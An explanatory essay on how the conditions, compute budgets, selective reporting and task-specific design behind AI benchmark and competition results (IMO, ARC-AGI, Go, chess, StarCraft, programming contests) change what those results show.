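Just after the 2025 IMO, the mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist there, argued that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a system gets and on how people report the results. He asked readers to imagine a national team whose leader is free to change the contest's format.

The team leader might give the students several days for each problem. He might keep to four and a half hours but put the students in a machine where months pass for them in that time. He could rewrite the questions in a form they find easier, hand out textbooks and algebra software, or let all six work on one problem together and tell each other about dead ends. He could steer them away from approaches he knew would fail. He could collect six solutions and submit only the best. If none was good enough, he could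 withdraw the team without anyone learning that it had taken part.

The students still produce the solutions in all these cases, but Tao argued that a team that would not reach bronze under the normal rules might reach gold in some of them. He concluded, in a passage that The Sizzle quotes, that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams has chosen and controlled the test conditions.

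DeepMind's 2024 result fits the analogy closely, since its systems had extra days and rewritten questions. The 2025 systems had neither, but the machine that speeds up time is still a fair description of a computer running many lines of reasoning at once. A data centre can do far more work than a student within the same time limit.

There is good evidence that such changes matter as much for models as Tao supposed they would for students. When *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, gave the 2025 problems to models already on sale, all of them scored below 40 per cent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles then got a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training, by using a program to organise its attempts. In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 42 when Das tested it and 35 when Cline, a company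 that makes coding software, tested it on the same problems.

One reply is that most of these changes are part of what a machine can do. Epoch AI took this view of AlphaProof's extra days, arguing that the interesting question was whether a system could solve such problems at all, because engineers can usually make it faster afterwards. By 2025 other systems were solving olympiad problems within the time limit, so this was a reasonable expectation. The argument also applies to software tools and parallel work. A mathematician who needs a lemma proved by Friday has no reason, except perhaps cost, to care whether the system tried a thousand approaches at once.

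Epoch AI was asking whether a machine can produce a proof, which is best tested under the most favourable conditions. Tao wanted to know whether one performer is better than another, which requires the same conditions for both, or at least known ones. The 2024 result is strong evidence that a machine could solve problem 6, but it does little to show that the machine was as good as a silver medallist.

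But the reply doesn't cover everything on Tao's list. If a person rewrites the question, suggests an approach or picks the best answer, that person has done some of the work. Companies that withdraw silently distort what the public hears, although this doesn't change what any machine can do. Suppose ten companies try an olympiad in private, and each has a 20 per cent chance of a gold score. The chance that at least one gets gold is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. If only the companies with gold scores announce their results, readers will think that AI is much more reliable than it is.

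Students can't hide a failure this way. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that their marks are published even when they score zero, and that no formal rules governed how AI took part in 2025. Companies choose what to report. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI noted that Google had published nothing about AlphaProof's performance on other well-known competitions since its 2024 success, and suspected that Google might release only impressive results.

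### Fifty attempts at one problem

Submitting only the best of several solutions has an effect that is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 5 per cent and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. The effect on a whole paper is even larger. A candidate with a 5 per cent chance on each of six problems would get a perfect score about once in 64 million sittings. With 50 attempts at each problem and a reliable way to identify correct answers, the chance rises to 62 per cent.

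It is difficult to tell which of the 50 proofs are right. If the candidate picks one at random, the chance that it is right is still 5 per cent. Suppose instead that the candidate uses a checker that accepts 90 per cent of correct proofs but also 10 per cent of wrong ones. On average, 2.5 of the 50 proofs are correct and 47.5 are wrong, so the checker accepts about 2.25 correct proofs and 4.75 wrong ones. A proof picked at random from those it accepts will be right about a third of the time, which is much better than 5 per cent but far below 92 per cent.

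AlphaProof had a nearly ideal checker, because a computer can verify a Lean proof mechanically. Translating the problems into a formal language therefore made them readable for the machine and also let it discard every faulty attempt. A model that writes in ordinary language has to judge its own arguments, as a student does. *MathArena* had the model write 32 solutions for each one submitted for grading and compare them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. This reportedly raised scores a good deal. Riehl compares such methods to several students working separately and then submitting only their best solution. She expects that this would raise human scores too.

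More attempts don't help when a system has no chance of solving a problem. One medium-difficulty 2024 problem that AlphaProof failed seems to require creativity. Epoch AI's analyst ran OpenAI's o4-mini-high on it 100 times without success. If the model had had a 5 per cent chance each time, it would have failed all 100 attempts only 0.6 per cent of the time, so its chance was almost certainly lower. Attempts by the same model also tend to miss the same idea, so a formula that treats them as independent usually overstates the chance that one will succeed.

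It also matters who picks the best attempt, and when. Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems several times each and kept the best score on each problem *after* the marking. A student who sat the paper twice, solving problems 1, 2 and 4 the first time and 1, 4 and 5 the second, would score 21 each time, but her best marks on each problem would add up to 28. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 30 points by this method, one above the gold threshold, and the advertised 12 cents was the price of its best run only. Two other AI models marked the proofs. The result is good evidence that a cheap model can sometimes write most of a gold-medal paper, but a single attempt marked by the olympiad's own markers might well have earned silver.

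Readers of the same test results can disagree about what a model solved. Riehl wrote that none of the released models in *MathArena*'s trial produced a completely correct solution, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) says Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 on the best of four tries. Perhaps Riehl looked at the averages and Epoch AI at the best result.

### Why a gold medal can be uninformative

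That analysis accepts the 2025 gold scores but argues that they were weak evidence of progress because of which problems were on the exam. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which run from 5 for the easiest olympiad problems to 50 for what he calls brutal ones. The five problems that both models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, and neither model even found the right answer.

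Earlier systems had solved harder problems than those five. Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from an American olympiad that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A new model could have shown a clear advance only on a problem rated between about 30 and 50, and the 2025 paper had none. In a different year, a model with the same ability might have won silver, and we might have learned more from the result.

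This argument about the problems is convincing, but the same analyst had been more doubtful beforehand, giving only a 5 per cent chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, normally the hardest of each day. Both companies' models solved problem 3, which was unusually easy for its position. That explains some of the surprise, but probably not all of it.

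Epoch AI does credit the 2025 models with better reliability. The models could submit only one answer per problem, and they produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no computer could check for them. By the argument about repeated attempts, this reliability is a real ability, because a system that can't recognise its own good proofs gains little from writing many.

Problem 1, the easiest for people, becomes simple once a contestant notices that some line must run along a side of a triangle of points. She can then remove that side and repeat the argument on a smaller triangle. Chen's solution covers this step in a sentence, while the two models took paragraphs of algebra. The marks don't reflect this difference, because a clumsy valid proof earns the same 7 points as an elegant one. None of the publicly available models solved the problem.

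### AlphaStar and the speed of a hand

Hand speed can decide a game of StarCraft II, whereas writing speed rarely decides a mathematics contest. In StarCraft II, a video game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, all at the same time. A professional gives several commands a second with mouse and keyboard, sees only a small part of the map in detail, and has to move the view to look elsewhere. A program connected directly to the game isn't slowed down by hands or eyes.

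In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, by five games to none. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent. Many players thought this average was misleading, because a large share of a professional's clicks are repeats that change nothing, while nearly all of AlphaStar's had a purpose. AlphaStar was also allowed about 50 actions in any five seconds, and it could use most of them within a second or two at the decisive moment of a battle. It then controlled individual units on several sides of a fight more precisely than any person could.

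The other complaint was that that version of AlphaStar could see everything visible on the whole map at once, while a person has to move a camera. In a live match the same month, Komincz beat a new version that also had to move a camera. But the new version had trained for only about a week, so we can't tell from its defeat how much the wider view had helped.

DeepMind tightened the conditions for the version it described in *Nature* that October. The program now had to use a camera view and could make at most 22 actions in five seconds, not counting repeats, and Wünsch approved these conditions. Playing anonymously on the game's public server, AlphaStar reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three of the game's factions and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players. This was less spectacular than ten straight wins against professionals, but it was better evidence that the program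 could plan. Some players still objected that limiting the number of clicks does not limit their accuracy, since a program never misses a small target.

How much to slow the machine depends on what the game is supposed to test. If the game only tests who can win, fast and accurate hands are part of the skill, and professionals train them for years. But DeepMind wanted to show good strategy, and superhuman clicking can win games for a player with a bad plan. The designers also balanced the game's units for human hands. Units that are mediocre under human control can become nearly unbeatable if the player moves each one separately, so removing the machine's limits changes that balance.

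### Programming contests with AI entrants

Programming contests avoid most disputes about marking because a computer does it, but there is still room to dispute whether people and machines compete under the same conditions. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, an OpenAI system had the same problems, judge and five-hour deadline as the student teams, but each team of three students had to share one computer. The system solved all 12 problems, and the best student team solved 11. OpenAI used more than one model to write programs and used one of them to select what to submit. Its solutions to 11 problems passed on the first submission, and the remaining problem took nine submissions.

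People could still win some contests in 2025. That July, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI system over ten hours at the AtCoder finals, in an event where nobody can find the perfect answer and the best approximation wins. At the 2026 finals, an OpenAI system nearly doubled the best human score, a lead too large to explain by one lucky submission. But it was doing a different kind of programming, so the two results can't be used to measure a year's progress.

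Some organisers now set the machines' test conditions themselves, as both Tao and *IMO 2025* wanted. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence gave AI models their own competition in 2026, with a ranking separate from the students', according to IOAI's *AI Model Track*. The committee of the informatics olympiad, the equivalent contest for young programmers, planned to discuss an AI competition in 2026 that would be "more proper and formal" than the previous year's, according to IOI's *IC 2026 Feb Minutes* (2026). Separate rankings make it easier to compare one company's model with another's, because neither company has chosen the rules, but an hour for a model is still not equivalent to an hour for a student.

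## How much should computing power and cost count?

An hour for a model also differs from an hour for a student because the model's owner can use as much hardware in that hour as she can afford. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked how much hardware contributed to a famous win by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. The program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and was about to play Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Brundage found the win impressive, but somewhat less so after he looked at the hardware AlphaGo had used.

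### AlphaGo on small and large machines

DeepMind had tested AlphaGo at two seconds per move, changing only the hardware. The smallest version used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that is good at running neural networks, and had an Elo rating of about 2200. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and its rating was well over 3000. A player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 99 per cent, and among human players a gap that size separates an amateur from a professional.

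The smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs, and Crazy Stone ran on slightly fewer CPUs and no GPU. So most of AlphaGo's lead came from a cluster bigger than any that earlier Go programmers had reported using. Brundage suggested keeping separate records for what a program can do with modest hardware and a small team, and for what it can do with massive hardware and a large team. Under that system, comparing the largest AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes results from the two records.

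Brundage wanted similar adjustments for data and effort. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games on a Go server, and 15 to 20 people had built it, some of them experts in computer Go, while one or two people at Facebook were building a rival. If DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, had achieved the same result at Go without being changed, he would have considered that much stronger evidence of progress in general methods. He didn't claim that these adjustments explained all of AlphaGo's lead. DeepMind's tests showed that its new networks made it stronger, but nobody had run the rival programs on a comparable cluster, so he couldn't tell how much of the lead would remain on similar hardware.

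AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one later that month. Brundage had extrapolated the hardware trend from two seconds a move to five minutes and estimated a rating of around 3500, about Lee's level. The result fit his projection, but DeepMind had also spent months improving the program, so the match doesn't show that hardware alone was enough.

A better check came in October 2017, when DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, even though that version used 48 chips. Hardware during play can't explain that result, so the method must have improved a great deal. In 2019 David Wu reported that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the training compute of comparable programs. Brundage was right that the Fan Hui match was weak evidence about the method,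 but anyone who took his adjustments as a reason to expect little more from it would have been badly wrong. He had said himself that success without human games should raise our estimate.

### Training costs and running costs

AlphaGo Zero needed four chips to play, but its training took far more computing power. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is more than 12 years of play, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once, on average.

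A developer pays for training once but pays for running on every task. If training costs T, the finished system does N tasks over its lifetime, and each task costs c to run, then

average cost per task = T/N + c.

Suppose a company spends $500 million to train a language model that then answers 10 billion requests. The training cost works out to 5 cents per request. If the model had answered only one request, that answer's share would be the full $500 million. AlphaGo was trained only to play Go, so its full training cost counts toward its results at Go, but it would be odd to count the full cost of training a general language model toward one proof or one exam.

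We treat people similarly. We don't add a mathematician's twenty years of schooling to the time she spent on a theorem, because the schooling also prepared her for everything else she does. But a university has to teach each new mathematician from the beginning, while a company can make as many copies of a trained model as it has machines to run them. N is therefore far larger for a model than for a person, and a training bill that is huge compared with the cost of one person's education may be small per task.

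### What 87.5 per cent cost in 2024, and what it costs now

The best-documented result that depended on running costs came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 attempted ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet devised in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The puzzles need no special knowledge, but for years language models did very badly at them. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 5 per cent.

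ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested an early version of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. The second run produced 5.7 billion tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt. So o3 made about 170 times as many attempts in the second run, apparently without reasoning any longer on each one.

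At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the shorter run cost $26 a puzzle and the longer one $4,560. The longer run solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

Those dollar figures are uncertain because OpenAI never sold the version that ARC Prize tested. The foundation first estimated that the longer run cost about $3,000 a puzzle, and later perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The present figure uses the price of a related model, $80 per million tokens. All these figures describe the same run and differ only in the assumed price. Counting tokens avoids this problem for one model but doesn't work for comparing different models. In tests of AI agents on office-style tasks, *Claw-Eval* (2026) found that DeepSeek V3.2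 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much.

Even so, no plausible correction could hide the fall in price since then.

| System | Tested around | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early version, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3, early version, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
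| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low setting | June 2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The price of nearly the same score fell by a factor of about 6,800 in eighteen months, from about 900 times what ARC Prize had paid people to less than a seventh of what it had paid them.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey of work on these puzzles by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, warns against reading such falls in cost as evidence of better algorithms. It attributes the drop between o3 and GPT-5.2 largely to running fewer attempts in parallel. The warning is fair about the size of the drop, since o3 already scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts and the last 12 points were extremely expensive. But OpenAI could not have run o3 fewer times and kept its 87.5 per cent. If a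 newer model reaches that score in a few attempts, each attempt must have become better, whether through better algorithms, more training or training on similar puzzles.

In December 2024 it was reasonable to say that o3 had shown a machine could solve the puzzles, but that it was too expensive to be worth using for them. The second judgement was out of date within about a year. ARC Prize had expected the cost to fall and advised readers to plan for it. The fall also makes the original result look more important, because o3 turned out to be an early, expensive version of something anyone can now buy. But 88 per cent at $4,560 a puzzle would be a very poor result if a company announced it today. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

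### What should we charge the person?

Setting $4,560 against a $5 payment compares a price with a wage. Wages are only one way to measure what a person puts in, and choosing another measure can change the ratio by a factor of thousands.

ARC Prize tried two of them on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of small video games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. One was to count what people were paid, which was $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games a session, so they earned $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The other was to price the energy their brains used. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a session uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, worth 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both figures and reports that the model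 scored 99.9 per cent in September 2026, at a cost of about $18,800. If the test still had the 55 games it had in June, that is about $340 a game, or 27 times the base pay and roughly 500,000 times the cost of the brain's energy.

ARC Prize considers energy the closer comparison, since most of the wage pays for people's time and willingness to take part. But the $340 must also cover more than energy, including chips, buildings, engineers and any profit OpenAI makes. An energy comparison would count only the data centre's electricity use. Comparing wages with prices is right for an employer who wants the games played, and comparing energy with energy suits a question about how efficient brains and chips are. The ratio of 500,000 compares a price with an energy cost, so it doesn't fit either purpose.

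Hours are no better as a measure, because a model's hours depend on how many machines its owner rents. In the games, people and models can both be measured by the number of actions they take. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. Counting actions measures how much experience each player needed to master a game, but ignores the computation between actions. By this measure Astra learned more efficiently, though at a much higher price.

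The price has begun to fall here too. *Tycho* (2026), which describes a program for playing these games, reports that GPT-6.2 Sol can now complete the public ones for about $35 a run. The developers built and tuned their program on those games, so it may do worse on unseen ones.

### Cost per success

A system that fails cheaply and often can still be a bargain. Let c be the cost of one attempt and p the chance that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, it takes 1/p of them on average to get one success, and if failures cost as much as successes, the average cost per success is

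c/p.

An AI agent that charges $10 an attempt and succeeds one time in twenty costs $200 per success. A human contractor who charges $300 and always succeeds costs more, although her success rate is far more impressive.

Failures don't always cost the same. Agents often stop soon after they succeed but carry on until the budget runs out when they fail. There are on average (1 − p)/p failures before the first success, so with separate costs for the two outcomes the average becomes

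c_success + c_failure × (1 − p)/p.

If a successful attempt costs $50, a failed one costs $100 and the probability of success, p, is 0.2, the expected cost of one success is 50 + 100 × 4 = $450. Someone also has to recognise the success. If every attempt costs c to run and v to check, the expected cost of one success rises from c/p to (c + v)/p. When an expert has to read every attempt, v can be much larger than c.

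*Claw-Eval* uses a stricter version, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all three trials. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.8 per cent of tasks at 63 cents a trial, so each solved task cost 3 × 0.63 / 0.708 = $2.67. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 48.4 per cent but cost 5 cents a trial, or 31 cents per solved task.

An average like this doesn't show which tasks a system can do. Flash's 31 cents covers only the tasks that Flash can solve reliably. The remaining tasks can cost much more, as results for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, show. *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.1 per cent for $0.98 a puzzle, GPT-5.4 Pro at 92.2 per cent for $17.60, and a panel of people at 100 per cent for $17.00. Per solved puzzle, Gemini costs $1.11 and GPT-5.4 Pro $19.09. Moving from Gemini to GPT-5.4 Pro costs about $405 for each additional puzzle solved, so hiring the panel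 is much cheaper.

### Sixty hours against two years

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the American standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000, and that expert review over two years had missed the weakness.

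HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many-dimensional space. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one until Mythos did. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to be as secure as the designers had intended. HAWK would then lose the efficiency that was its main attraction, and the designers withdrew it from the competition.

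The ratio of two years to 60 hours, about 290, is a poor measure of how much faster the model was than the experts. Several copies of Mythos worked in parallel during the 60 hours, and the two years are the length of a review in which specialists also examined other schemes and did other work. Nobody has published how many hours they spent on HAWK. Money gives a rougher but fairer comparison. If a specialist costs $100 an hour, $100,000 pays for 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

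HAWK's own designers suspect that a specialist could have found the attack in six months. Léo Ducas, one of them, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Daan van Gent, who had worked on one with a colleague, believes that only a modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week, though the search was easier if that person already knew that an attack existed. Ducas and van Gent have some reason to play down the machine's part, as Anthropic has to play it up. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, also found no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack, only known tools finally applied thoroughly.

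The Anthropic researcher who supervised Mythos was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave it advice on project management, which counts in the model's favour. The $100,000 therefore paid for computation and not for a specialist's ideas, except those Mythos read in the published literature. However, that is the cost of one successful search, and c/p must also account for the searches that found nothing. If one search in five breaks a scheme, at $100,000 each, the cost per broken scheme is $500,000. Anthropic reports several other attacks but no success rate.

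The bill also excludes the work of checking the result. This was easy for HAWK because anyone can run the attack on a weakened version and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's other main result, a faster attack on a reduced form of the AES cipher, also cost about $100,000, but its researchers then spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to confirm it. At $100 an hour, 400 hours would add $40,000.

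### Does money count against a result?

One view is that we should discount computing power because it reflects how much money someone had, not how good their method was. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* takes a version of this position, treating the efficient use of resources as part of intelligence. A better method can sometimes make up for a smaller budget. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports a score of 57.5 per cent on the original puzzles at 25 cents per puzzle, compared with 53.6 per cent at about $29 per puzzle for a 2024 system. The two systems took the test under different rules, so the hundredfold saving is only approximate.

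The opposing view is that turning computation into results is the achievement. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gives the classic argument for it in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision across seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped only at first. Eventually somebody overtook them with a general method, search or learning, that kept improving as computation became cheaper. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive search, many computer-chess researchers complained that this was "brute force" and not how people play. Sutton regards them as bad losers who had chosen the wrong approach.

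Few methods can make use of a large budget, though his argument is sometimes taken to mean that anyone with enough money can get the result. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $10,000 to run on ARC-AGI-3 in June 2026 and scored 1.5 per cent. In one level of a game, it spent some 490 actions trying five contradictory theories of how the game worked, and with more money it would probably just have tried a sixth. Three months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 in ARC Prize's standard set-up. With its reasoning switched off, Astra cost nearly $50,000 and scored 35.2 per cent. ARC Prize made the same point about o3 in 2024, arguing that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to o3's score. Even Brundage, after all his adjustments, considered it an important finding that AlphaGo kept getting stronger as DeepMind added hardware.

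Much of this dispute depends on how well the old method would have performed with the new budget. AlphaGo's win would be due mostly to money if Crazy Stone could have reached professional level on 280 GPUs, and to AlphaGo's design if Crazy Stone would have stayed an amateur. Such an experiment is possible in principle, but it is expensive and does little for its funder's reputation, so people usually have to argue without one.

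Discounting for computing power is right for a judge deciding which of two research groups had the better idea, or for a university laboratory choosing a method to run on its single machine. Sutton's view, which concerns what wins over decades, is the better guide to what well-funded companies and governments will soon be able to do, especially since the cost of a result may fall from thousands of dollars to less than one dollar within a year or two. A customer can ignore this argument and compare the price per success. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models for buyers, found GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40 per cent of the cost per task, which was reason enough to prefer Astra for similar work. It makes no difference to people who rely on a signature scheme whether an attacker broke it with a brilliant idea or with $100,000 of computation.

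## How much of the result comes from design and training for the one task?

Besides computing power, people put their own knowledge into a machine, so its results may reflect their abilities more than the machine's. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) describes an engineer who works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test puzzle and writes a program that can solve every puzzle of that kind. Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof on it. Unlike the engineer, the program could not go on to solve other kinds of puzzle.

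*Task-specific design* is the knowledge, data, hardware or training that people put into a system for one task. It can be indirect. For example, DeepMind's searchless chess network learned from Stockfish's estimates, so much of its skill comes from the work of the people who built Stockfish. Board games show how task-specific design changes the meaning of a result, because the builders of champion programs supplied less and less of it between 1997 and 2017.

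### What people put into Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. According to its builders (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*), the machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed for chess alone, and it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match.

A chess program that looks ahead has to stop at some point and judge the position it has reached. Deep Blue did this by adding up values for about 8,000 patterns, most of which people had devised and tuned by hand. A rook, for example, is worth more on a column with no pawns in its way. Deep Blue's builders gave a rook about half of that bonus even when a pawn from its own side stood in the way, provided the pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues consider this refinement critical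 to the second game, which Deep Blue won.

After Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, the team spent most of the time before the rematch working on how the machine evaluated positions. Several of the new patterns dealt with weaknesses exposed in the 1996 games or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions. A second database summarised 700,000 grandmaster games and steered the machine towards moves that strong players had chosen. In the second game of the rematch, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the book and the next eight from this summary, so it did not start searching until move 18.

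The win showed that people who understood chess could combine that understanding with very fast hardware to produce better play than any person's. It was little evidence that the machine had any other ability. This disappointed some researchers, because in the 1970s many had expected a program to need planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess well. Chollet points out that people use these abilities when they play, but a program can win without them.

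### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo learned what makes a good Go position from games, not from rules written by its builders. Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on a Go server (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The network correctly predicted 57.0 per cent of the moves in a million positions they had held back for testing. They then improved it through games against earlier versions of itself, and used such games to train a second network to estimate who was winning.

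AlphaGo's developers still gave it some Go knowledge by hand. One input indicated whether a move would start a successful *ladder*, a forced chase that can run across the board. Without the hand-made inputs, the network's accuracy fell only to 55.7 per cent. The human games seem to have mattered more. The self-trained version of the first network won more than 80 per cent of games against the version that only imitated people, yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the imitation-only version. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

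So AlphaGo's win, unlike Deep Blue's, was evidence that a machine could learn to judge positions without being told how. But AlphaGo had learned from people. A few months after the match with Lee Sedol, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that "machine learning is still 99% human work" (Vanian 2016, *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress*). He meant that people had built AlphaGo's networks and chosen their training data. The 99 per cent isn't a measurement, but in 2016 it was reasonable to suspect that AlphaGo depended on centuries of human play.

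AlphaGo Zero was a test of this suspicion, because its builders removed the human games and the hand-made inputs. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. In each position, its network suggested moves, and a search that looked ahead usually found better ones. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which made the next search stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee.

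DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better and played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. DeepMind then tested a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, against AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and learning method but had started from human games and used hand-made inputs. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. This shows that a program can play far better than people without having seen their games. It doesn't prove that human knowledge held Master back, since the two programs may have trained for different lengths of time.

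People still contributed a great deal to AlphaGo Zero's method. Two changes to the network's design were worth about 600 Elo points each, and one of them came from research on recognising images. AlphaGo Zero was also slow to learn some of the knowledge its builders had withheld. It learned about ladders, which human beginners are taught in their first lessons, only late in its training.

Silver and colleagues went a step further with AlphaZero by removing features that suited only Go, such as training on rotated and mirrored boards, and using almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. In chess training, it overtook Stockfish after four hours and found all twelve of the most popular human openings for itself. The results in three games were much better evidence for the method than another win at Go would have been, because nobody had designed the method around one game. But the researchers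 trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that beat Stockfish could not play shogi.

DeepMind described both programs as learning from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called such claims overstated. DeepMind's own list of what AlphaZero received partly supports him. AlphaZero had the exact rules, which its search used to simulate future positions, and a network whose layout matched the board. People also invented the search, so AlphaZero didn't have to discover the idea of looking ahead. However, a human beginner also receives the rules, and none of this shows a player which moves are good. It is accurate to say that AlphaZero started with no knowledge of chess strategy, but not that it started as a blank slate.

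AlphaZero made up for the missing knowledge by playing 44 million games of chess against itself, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day.

### Buying skill

Chollet argues that experimenters can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, either by building in prior knowledge, as IBM did, or by supplying practice data. He imagines a program that stores a good response to every situation it has seen. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and responds in the same way. With unlimited practice data, this program could play any video game well, even though it only looks up stored responses.

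One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the team game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

A woman who plays chess very well must have learned it from fairly little practice, since nobody is born knowing the game or lives long enough to play it 44 million times. She must also have learned it using abilities that would have helped her learn other things. We can therefore infer much more about her from her chess than we can about a program that plays equally well. Chollet concludes that we should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, not by the skills it has.

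His formula uses three quantities. For each task, he imagines the shortest program that performs well enough and measures the other quantities as shares of its length.

- *Priors* are the share of this solution that the system already contains before it practises.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that practice gives it. A slow learner who needs to see the same thing ten times has to count it each time.
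- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share still missing for someone who has the initial system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. If the test is just like the practice, this is zero.

Roughly, each task then contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over the different ways the practice could go. Chollet weights each task by how much we value it, and takes the average over a chosen range of tasks.

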